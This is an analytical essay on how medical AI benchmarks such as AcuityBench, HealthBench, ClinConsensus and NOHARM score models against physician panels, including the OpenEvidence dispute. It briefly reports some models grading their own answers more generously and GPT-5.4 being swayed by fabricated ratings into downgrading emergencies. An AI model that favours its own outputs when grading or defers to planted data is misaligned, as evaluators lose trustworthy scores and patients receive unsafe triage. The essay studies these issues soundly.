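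Defenders of the format reply that scores rise with experience, as they should if the test measures clinical judgement. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, fourth-year students averaged 68.9 and third-year students 64.0, while 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4, compared with 64.9 for a group of 105 students. The test evidently measures something people gain in training. But the differences are about five points, smaller than the typical spread within the student groups, and scores would also rise if trainees learned to use the scale as their teachers do. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage maintained in a letter the following year, *Script concordance tests* (2014), that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence.

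Supporters of script concordance testing came to take the problem seriously. Lubarsky and Dory had helped write *Script concordance testing* (2013), a guide for educators. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (2018), they and their colleagues used published datasets to study the problem, and they accept that such findings undermine the claim that scores reflect how examinees reason.

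One option is to replace the panel's spread of ratings with a single consensus rating. *ER-Reason* (2025) does this for script concordance questions based on real emergency-room notes. Two attending physicians rate each step separately, and a third settles their disagreements. This prevents illogical answer keys in which two opposite ratings both count as right, but it also brings back the single answer key for questions on which physicians often disagree.

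### How AcuityBench sorts clear cases from ambiguous ones

*AcuityBench* takes the opposite approach and keeps the physicians' votes. Linzmayer and colleagues, mostly emergency physicians at Columbia University, collected 914 descriptions of health problems: 369 conversations from HealthBench, 362 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, 60 synthetic messages to a clinic and 123 vignettes from two earlier triage studies. The possible answers for each case are the four levels of urgency used in the ChatGPT Health study: A (staying at home), B (an appointment within weeks), C (an appointment within two days) and D (the emergency department).

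For 247 cases, the researchers could carry over the labels from the original datasets. Twenty emergency physicians labelled the other 667, with five working independently on each case. A physician who found two neighbouring levels equally reasonable could choose both.

To decide which of the 667 cases were ambiguous, the researchers compared the answers of every pair of physicians. They squared the number of levels between the two answers and averaged the squares over all the pairs. A physician who chose two levels counted as agreeing with anyone who chose either. The researchers classified a case as ambiguous if its average was above 0.75.

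Suppose one physician chooses B, two choose C and two choose D. Six of the ten pairs are one level apart, which adds 6. The two pairs of B with D are two levels apart, which adds 2 × 4 = 8. The other two pairs agree and add nothing. The average is 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4, so the case is ambiguous.

Suppose three physicians choose C and two choose D. Six of the ten pairs of physicians differ by one level, so the average difference is 0.6 and the case counts as "consensus" with C as its key. A model that answers D is then marked wrong, although two of the five physicians would also have sent the patient to the emergency department. Disagreements of only one level can never put a case over the threshold, so *AcuityBench* still has a single-key problem in its consensus cases.

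| Group | Cases labelled by the panel | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 450 | 0.863 |
| Ambiguous | 217 | 0.041 |
| Both together | 667 | 0.545 |

The gap between 0.863 and 0.041 is expected, because sorting cases by agreement would produce a high alpha in one group and a low one in the other whatever had caused the disagreement. The alpha for all the cases, 0.545, is a better guide to how far these physicians agree about urgency. The consensus group has 697 cases, including the 247 with carried-over labels.

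In 70 of the 217 ambiguous cases, the ratings spanned the whole scale: one physician would have kept the patient at home and another would have sent the same patient to an emergency department. Some of these physicians may have missed something, but nobody tested how much of the disagreement was error. The researchers had already excluded some HealthBench cases that contained too little information to judge, such as one that consisted only of "infant crying 2 hours", though a parent might well send that message in practice.

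On the 527 consensus cases with one accepted answer, twelve models scored from 53.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 85.3% (Claude Opus 4.7). When the models instead replied in prose and GPT-4.1 judged which triage level each reply conveyed, every model under-triaged more often. Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rate rose from 7% to about 25%. In emergencies, the replies often opened with milder advice, such as calling a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. GPT-4.1 had to choose one letter for each reply based on its main recommendation. Some of the increase may therefore come from conditional advice that a patient could have used, but in an emergency the instruction to go to hospital should come first.

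### Two ways to measure the distance from a panel

For the ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model the same question five times, with a setting that lets its answers vary. They then compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the physicians' answers, using two measures of the difference. The physicians' spread is a soft label, like those in MENTAT, except that it comes directly from votes.

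Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the four levels as unrelated categories. It first averages the two distributions and then measures how far each of them is from that average:

divergence = ½ × KL(model, average) + ½ × KL(panel, average)

KL(P, M) = sum over the levels of P × log(P ÷ M)

P is the share of answers at a given level, and M is the average share at that level. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If they have no level in common, it is about 0.69 with the natural logarithms the paper uses, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms.

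Wasserstein-1 distance takes the order of the levels into account. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of levels it moves. It can be calculated by adding up the differences between the cumulative shares:

distance = |difference at A| + |difference at A or B| + |difference at A, B or C|

The panel from before has shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 over levels A to D. If a model always answers C, the average of the two distributions is 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The model's distance from that average is log₂(1 ÷ 0.7), or 0.51 bits, and the panel's is 0.28 bits. The divergence is the mean of these distances, about 0.40 bits. A model that always answers D gets the same result, because C and D have equal support and the measure doesn't depend on the order of the levels.

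The Wasserstein distances differ, at 0.6 for "always C" and 0.8 for "always D". Turning "always C" into the panel's distribution requires moving 0.2 of the probability one level down to B and 0.4 one level up to D. For "always D", 0.4 has to move one level down to C and 0.2 two levels down to B.

| Model's answers | Divergence (bits) | Divergence (natural logs) | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
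| Always A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| Always B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Always C | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Always D | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| C 60% of the time, D 40% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Same split as the panel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance is the more useful measure for triage. Telling this patient to stay at home is a much worse mistake than telling them to see a doctor within weeks, and its Wasserstein distance is nearly twice as large.

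### Are the models further from the panel than a physician would be?

No model came close to the physicians' spread of opinion. The divergences, in natural logs, ranged from 0.245 to 0.327 and the Wasserstein distances from 0.816 to 0.957. These are some of the results, alongside accuracy on the clear cases:

| Model | Accuracy on clear cases | Divergence | Wasserstein-1 distance | Panel median changed |
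|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 0.266 | 0.899 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 0.252 | 0.957 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 0.277 | 0.858 | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 0.245 | 0.816 | 34.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 0.246 | 0.816 | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 0.321 | 0.925 | 36.4% |

Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are more concentrated than expert opinion. That is true, but a physician who gives one answer is just as concentrated. In the example, a panel member who always gave the same answer would have an average divergence of 0.30 and an average Wasserstein distance of 0.80. Those figures are close to the models' averages of 0.270 and 0.882, although they come from one invented case and so aren't a baseline for the benchmark. The paper reports distances only for models, but the researchers could calculate the physicians' distances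 from the ratings they already have.

The Qwen 2.5 7B results are another reason for caution. This small model got more than 40% of the clear cases wrong, yet it tied for the lowest Wasserstein distance and had nearly the lowest divergence. A model with a poor grasp of medicine will spread its answers out, which improves its score on both measures when the physicians' answers are spread out too.

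The last column comes from a different test, in which the researchers replaced each physician in turn with the model's most frequent answer and checked whether the panel's median changed. Across the twelve models, it changed in 32% to 39% of substitutions. These rates can't be called high or low without the same figure for real physicians, because replacing one physician with another would often change the median too. In the example, the median is C. A replacement who answers B or C never changes it, while one who answers D changes it to D in three of the five possible swaps. If 40% of physicians would answer D, a randomly chosen replacement physician would change the median 24% of the time.

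The substitution test also conflicts with the distance measures. Linzmayer and colleagues favor a model if Krippendorff's alpha rises when it joins the panel, and GPT-5-mini raised alpha most, by 0.096. A model that reliably picks the middle of a divided panel's answers will raise agreement, but its answers will look too concentrated on the distance measures. A model that reproduced the panel's disagreement would leave alpha roughly unchanged.

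Pooling up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro brought the models closer to the physicians, reducing the divergence to 0.191 and the Wasserstein distance to 0.738. But more than half of the pooled answers fell on one level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. The 8.3% is based on entropy, a measure of spread. The share of cases with a physician majority could be much higher, because a panel of one B, three Cs and one D has a majority and still counts as ambiguous.

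The way the cases were chosen also widens the gap. Suppose 85% of all physicians would choose C for some patient, 10% D and 5% B. That is a fairly clear case, but about 8% of five-person panels would include both a B and a D, which would put it in the ambiguous group. A second panel would usually agree more than the first. Like a second panel, the models played no part in selecting the cases, so new physicians would show some of the same apparent overconfidence on them.

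### Do five answers make a distribution?

Five physicians are too few to show how opinion is divided. If 40% of emergency physicians would send a patient to hospital, a panel of five has only a 35% chance of including exactly two who would. Estimating the true share to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 physicians per case, or nearly 20,000 ratings for the 217 cases.

Sampling only five answers from a model adds a similar error. Suppose the true split among physicians is 20% B, 40% C and 40% D, and a model answers in exactly those proportions. The Wasserstein distance between five of its answers and those of five physicians will average 0.43, even though the underlying proportions are identical. A model that always answers C averages 0.60. In some cases, most of the distance between a real model and the panel could therefore be sampling noise, which also hides much of the difference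 between a model that matches the physicians' split and one that never varies. Linzmayer and colleagues acknowledge that sampling affects their distances, but they don't report how large the distances would be for a perfect match.

More samples would reduce the noise but would not show that repeated answers measure uncertainty. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, repeatedly gave an older model the same 20 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was right every time on nine of them, wrong every time on ten, and right 90% of the time on the last. Judged by its consistency, the model would have seemed certain about at least 19 of the 20 cases, including the ten it always got wrong.

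Asking a model how sure it is lets it give a firm recommendation and admit doubt at the same time. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions and had each model state its confidence from 0% to 100%. Stated confidence can be badly calibrated, however, as it was in some of the models that Boie and colleagues tested.

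### Should one adviser reproduce a panel's disagreement?

If a model's answers were split in the same proportions as the example panel's, then of every five patients with the same symptoms, it would tell one to see a doctor within weeks, two to see one within two days, and two to go to the emergency department. Patients don't benefit from an answer picked at random from the range of medical opinion. A good physician who knows that colleagues disagree still recommends one course of action, explains the doubt and says what would change the advice.

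The spread of opinion doesn't determine what to recommend either. If the panel is divided between C and D, the right choice depends on how bad a missed emergency would be compared with an unnecessary hospital visit. On average, the pooled models recommended care 0.32 levels more urgent than the physicians did, and the paper treats this as a bias. It may be one, since needless visits crowd emergency departments, but some extra caution is reasonable in an adviser that can't examine the patient.

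A better argument for mirroring the panel's split concerns scale. When physicians disagree and the minority is right, some patients still get the right advice. If everyone consults the same model and it always sides with the majority, they all get the same wrong advice. However, random answers would spare only some of these patients, by chance, and would give others the wrong advice in cases where the majority is right. Telling each patient which fact the decision depends on would help more of them.

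*AcuityBench* reports some evidence that a model can do this. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings for all 217 ambiguous cases and asked it to choose one level and name the question that divided the panel. The model changed its earlier answer in 70 cases. It chose a different level from the panel's in 77 of the 165 cases with a clear plurality answer, so it was not just following the votes.

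An emergency physician who had not been on the panel then reviewed 20 of the cases. The reviewer saw the panel's ratings and chose a level before reading GPT-5.4's explanation, which was not labeled as written by a model. The reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4's level in 10 cases and with the panel's median in 6, but rated GPT-5.4's account of the uncertainty 4.75 out of 5 on average and never below 4.

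The difference between 10 and 6 is weak evidence. The researchers picked cases in which the ratings spanned the whole scale and GPT-5.4 had changed its answer, so the 20 cases aren't typical even of the ambiguous group. In at least six, the median was a pair of levels, such as "C or D", so a reviewer who named one level couldn't match it exactly.

In two cases, the reviewer and GPT-5.4 agreed on what the decision depended on but chose different answers. One patient had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. Both thought the decision depended on whether the difference was new or had always been there, but the reviewer chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose home. After another patient's possible contact with a bat, they again agreed on the deciding question, but the reviewer chose home and GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department. In both cases, the most useful reply would ask the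 patient that question or explain what to do for each answer. A score based only on the final letter would not reflect that the two had understood the case in the same way.

Seeing other people's ratings can also mislead a model. The researchers took 20 emergencies on which all five physicians had agreed and added made-up ratings that showed disagreement. GPT-5.4 downgraded six of them, including one to staying at home. It did better on 20 cases that the physicians had unanimously considered safe to monitor at home, sending only two patients to a doctor. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the facts of the case still mattered most. But six missed emergencies in 20 is a poor result, even if GPT-5.4 might have missed one or two without the false ratings.

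### Matching the panel or giving a defensible answer

The scoring rules can now be compared on the same panel of one B, two Cs and two Ds. The table shows the average credit for five ways of answering, and the last column shows the Wasserstein distance, for which lower is better:

| Model's answers | Script concordance credit | Any level with one vote | Any level with two votes | Distance from panel |
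|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Always D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Same split as the panel | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The script concordance test and the distance measures both use the panel's full range of answers, but a model does best on the script concordance test by always choosing the most popular answer, and on the distance measures by giving each answer as often as the panel did. Giving minority answers that often would lower its script concordance score.

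Accepting any defensible answer fits the patient's situation better because it doesn't penalise a model for taking one side of a reasonable disagreement, but it is lenient. *AcuityBench* uses this rule for 170 consensus cases in which two neighbouring levels were acceptable, and the models scored between 74.1% and 91.2%. Of those cases, 91 accepted C or D and 48 accepted B or C, so a program that always answered C would score 82%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 83%, largely by answering C. It was right on every case that accepted C or D but on only 13% of those that accepted A or B.

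That weakness is manageable if the same model also has to answer clear cases, where always saying C would score only 15%. The rule still doesn't measure whether a model can identify a case as ambiguous. To test that, a benchmark could include a second question after the recommendation, about how many of 100 emergency physicians would choose each level. The Wasserstein distance would be a good way to score the answer. A model that recommended D and predicted a split of 0, 20, 40 and 40 would get full credit for both answers, without having to give different patients different advice. Physicians outside the panel could answer the same two questions, which would show how well an individual expert knows where colleagues disagree.

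## Do physician-written rubrics solve the problem?

Physician-written rubrics solve part of the problem. A model that answers in its own words can recommend either of two defensible treatments and get the same score, if the rubric allows both. But physicians still decide what the rubric rewards, and a grader decides whether an answer meets it, so the score can still depend on a single opinion at either step.

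### Scoring two different plans

A rubric lists criteria for one case. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful:

score = points earned ÷ the most points an answer could earn

Suppose a healthy 30-year-old has a scan that shows uncomplicated appendicitis and asks what to do next. Physicians write five criteria and set a pass mark of 60%. One answer recommends surgery that day, another recommends antibiotics, and a third recommends painkillers and rest at home.

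| Criterion | Points | Surgery | Antibiotics | Painkillers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends surgery or antibiotics | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains the main advantage and drawback of each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent attention | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Asks about allergies | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Advises leaving the appendicitis untreated | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Total, of a possible 20 | | 17 | 17 | −7 |

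The first two answers pass with 85% and the third fails.

Now suppose a surgeon writes the rubric alone, and the first criterion is "recommends removing the appendix". The antibiotics answer drops to 9 points, or 45%, and fails. The rubric works like an answer key, but this is harder to notice because only one of its five criteria requires a specific treatment.

The rubric also favors long answers. A physician who wrote only "You should have your appendix out today" would earn 8 of the 20 points, or 40%, and fail even though the advice is defensible. A model's answer that discussed both treatments, the warning signs and allergies could earn all 20, even if it barely indicated which treatment to choose.

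### HealthBench and its physician baseline

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric, and a group of 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who compare HealthBench with their own benchmark in *ClinConsensus*, add that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. They also report that language models generated most of the conversations. The model being tested writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 judges whether that reply meets each criterion. No criterion has a minimum score, so clear communication can make up for a missing clinical step.

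The 22.5% disagreement rate that Borgohain and Mariathas found concerns whether a reply met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric. Two physicians could agree that the antibiotics answer does not recommend removing the appendix but disagree about whether it should.

OpenAI also had physicians write replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working without AI scored lowest in tests with models from September 2024, but they could improve those models' replies by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians' replies. OpenAI acknowledged that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

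HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, alongside a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that physicians wrote the conversations and that other physicians reviewed the material in several stages, which should remove some of the criteria that only one physician would defend. The physicians who supplied the baseline had unlimited time and could search the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the April scores below, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives those from September:

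| Who or what answered | Score | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April |
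| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April |
| Physicians | 43.7 | April |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | April |

OpenAI adjusted the September scores for answer length, so the two sets may not be exactly comparable. By making the adjustment, OpenAI also acknowledged that longer answers would otherwise have an advantage.

Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples came from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail, and that hard cases are over-represented 3.5 times. Before launch, clinicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations and, according to Digital Watch, rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, yet the same product scores 59.0 on the benchmark. Much of a rubric score must therefore reflect how many of the listed points an answer covers on difficult cases, so the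 physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that they were wrong more than half the time.

GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points higher when it ran inside the clinicians' product. That gain is more than twice the 4.4-point lead that the model had over physicians without the product. The product may help the model look things up, or lead it to write the kind of answer that scores well on rubrics. Physicians might also have scored higher if they had first seen a few high-scoring answers.

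A separate comparison suggests that the models' lead doesn't come only from the rubrics. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians judged 3,500 responses directly and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. However, OpenAI also ran this comparison. The company says its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and shapes how ChatGPT answers. The network has more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, so it probably includes many of the people behind HealthBench. Using their feedback is a sensible way to improve a product, but it gives a model an advantage over physicians by letting it learn the preferences of the people who write the test, much as the model in the 100-question example learned the keys.

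OpenAI also tested its competitors' models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 instead, so the score for Fable 5.1 includes answers from Opus 5.

### Can a model grade free-text answers?

Philipp and colleagues tested this directly with MedQADE, a set of German flashcard questions they built. Ten physicians and nine models graded five models' answers to 3,800 questions. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict at a Cohen's kappa of 0.694. Comparing each physician with the rest gave a kappa of 0.709.

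The best model is therefore nearly as good a grader as a physician on these questions, but two other results are less reassuring. Four of the five models that had also answered the questions graded their own answers more generously than models from other families did, and five of six comparisons between models of the same family also leaned towards more generous grading. Models also tended to give a definite mark where a physician would decline to judge. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, while seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never did.

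Medical advice is also harder to grade than answers to single-answer questions. On HealthBench, physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and Borgohain and Mariathas report the same range for agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians. Random grading errors mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a consistent tendency to be strict or lenient, or to favor one family of models, does not.

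Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than physicians. On the same answers, two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, while GPT-5.1 marked 36.9%. Physicians often disagreed with each other about advice that was only implied. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the cardiovascular warning signs but gave only general advice, while the criteria required specifics such as when to seek emergency care. Physicians disagreed about whether to give it credit.

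### Giving credit only above a threshold

*ClinConsensus* consists of 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, wanted a score that doesn't reward a few scattered correct points. They had physicians answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so an answer earns nothing unless it meets at least 10:

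credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than 10

An answer that meets 10 criteria gets 4.8%, one that meets 15 gets 28.6%, and one that meets all 30 gets 100%.

This leaves room for disagreement, because an answer can miss 20 criteria and still score above zero. No single physician's preference can make an answer fail unless the answer is right at the threshold. But above the threshold, every missed criterion lowers the score by the same 4.8 points, whether it concerns a dangerous drug interaction or a reminder about health insurance. There are also no negative points, so an answer can pass the threshold and still contain dangerous advice. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for future work.

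GPT-5.2, the best of 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9% with the threshold. Grok 4.1 Fast, in last place, met 39.6% and scored 17.8%. The scoring formula produces most of these gaps of about 20 points, although Zheng and colleagues interpret them as a sign that many answers collect isolated points without covering enough of the case. If GPT-5.2 had met 52.1% of the criteria in every case, every answer would have cleared the threshold, but the model would have scored 31.6%, slightly below its actual score. The threshold did not change the ranking of the 11 models.

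The threshold is more useful for finding particular weaknesses. In 160 cases, no model met 10 criteria. An average over all criteria also hides that the models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case.

The scores also don't show that models fall short of physicians. The physicians' answers met 34.0% of the criteria, a smaller share than any model's, even though physicians graded them and GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, graded the models. The median physician answer met 9 criteria, so at least half would have missed the threshold and scored zero. Most of the physicians were residents, who are still in specialist training, and they may have written short answers. Even so, a threshold that at least half of physicians' answers miss is a poor definition of an adequate answer.

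Alibaba has an interest in the results because it makes the Qwen models. Before the test, the researchers removed cases on which answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50%. They didn't screen with Qwen, so cases on which only Qwen scored well could remain. Qwen3.5 Plus still came fourth. It moved into the top three when the researchers used their own grader, which they had built on Qwen and trained on physicians' judgements. This grader matched physicians' judgements more closely than GPT-5.1 did, so the higher rank could reflect either more accurate grading or a bias toward Qwen models.

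Rubrics of this kind take a lot of physician time to write. Each case took 8 to 16 physician-hours, so writing all 2,500 took about 30,000 hours, roughly 110 times as long as re-marking MedQA.

### Admitting only cases that every specialist approves

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) excludes cases that specialists dispute before testing begins. Its cases come from real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. Three physicians picked 149 candidates. A case could enter the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it independently approved both the case and its recommendations. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and ten variants of each case.

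Three physicians then rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good plan should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less means it should not. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Actions in the middle of the scale have no harm rating. Physicians could also mark actions as acceptable alternatives to one another, which avoids listing both surgery and antibiotics as "required".

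Requiring unanimous approval makes the recommendations much more reliable than a majority vote would. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of missing a bad recommendation. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, but at least two will miss it, which is enough for a majority to approve it, 10.4% of the time.

The same rule tends to remove cases on which specialists differ. Suppose researchers start with 100 settled cases, where 95% of specialists would approve the recommendations, and 100 contested ones, where 60% would. If three independent reviewers must all approve, about 86 settled and 22 contested cases remain, so the contested share falls from 50% to 20%. NOHARM's process is less strict because reviewers could ask for changes. In 61% of cases, they either adjusted the recommendations, for example by adding an acceptable alternative, or supplied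 missing details. An appendicitis case might therefore be kept if the reviewers accepted both treatments, but it would be removed if each side considered the other's treatment a mistake.

The results therefore apply to questions on which specialists can agree. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, compared with 37% for a plan to do nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Requiring all three physicians to call an error severe probably makes these rates too low, because if each has an 80% chance of doing so, all three will agree only 51% of the time. The rates may also be inflated, because the grading model often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The grader agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.804 compared with 0.784), but Wu and colleagues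 describe it as very strict about omissions.

Eight language models also generated the rubric's possible actions, which physicians then merged and checked. An unusual but sensible plan that none of the models generated might therefore receive no credit.

The tools built for clinicians did best on NOHARM, ahead of the leading general models. A 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion and started a public dispute.

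### The OpenEvidence dispute

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, appeared on 12 June 2026. It compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models won on MedQA and again on HealthBench, where EMARKETER gives these scores:

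| System | HealthBench | Physicians' rating, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The ratings in the last column come from a third test, which the researchers added after a referee objected to the first two. According to the published *Peer Review File* (2026), the original version used only MedQA and HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the sole grader on HealthBench. The referee pointed out that OpenAI had built HealthBench, the grader and one of the leading models being tested, and that any of the general models might have been trained on the public questions. The researchers then replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same general models that were being tested. This is only a partial fix,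 given what Philipp and colleagues found about models grading their own answers.

In the third test, 12 US physicians rated answers to 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a GPT system at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. The physicians didn't know which system had written each answer, and all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and publicly alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). In a LinkedIn post that Kucharski quotes, the company argued that other models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers, and that HealthBench scores responses largely on "arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices". It gave the example of a response that scored 20% worse for not using a particular email header. UpToDate objected that the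 sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it.

OpenEvidence's two criticisms of the benchmarks have some merit. The questions in both sets were public, as the referee had noted. A criterion about an email header may be fair if the user asked for one, but it doesn't measure medical knowledge. The ranking of the general models also depended on the test. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 8.7 points on OpenAI's benchmark, but physicians rated Gemini slightly higher.

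Neither criticism accounts for the physicians' ratings, which didn't use public questions or a model as grader. Style did affect those ratings, though. The physicians gave OpenEvidence an average of 2.84 for clarity, which implies an average of about 3.37 for correctness, completeness and safety. If Claude scored about the same on all four criteria, clarity accounts for roughly 60% of the gap between Claude and OpenEvidence. The physicians also found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. The study is decent evidence that physicians preferred the general models' answers, but much weaker evidence that those answers were safer.

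Every party has something at stake. OpenEvidence sells one of the losing products, and AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* puts the company's valuation at $17 billion. Kucharski notes that in 2025 OpenEvidence itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam. OpenEvidence says the researchers asked for access to its system to power their own competing tool and published after it declined. Oermann told Spichak that the researchers stand by the results and disclosed their interests as the rules require. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence above the general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

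Wu and colleagues, who wrote NOHARM, have less reason to favor the clinical tools because several of them consult for Google or Meta, which make general models. NOHARM's result may differ from the *Nature Medicine* one because it scores specific actions in answers to physicians' questions, while HealthBench also rewards good communication with the public. When told to give complete answers, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, although the clinical tools stayed ahead as a group.
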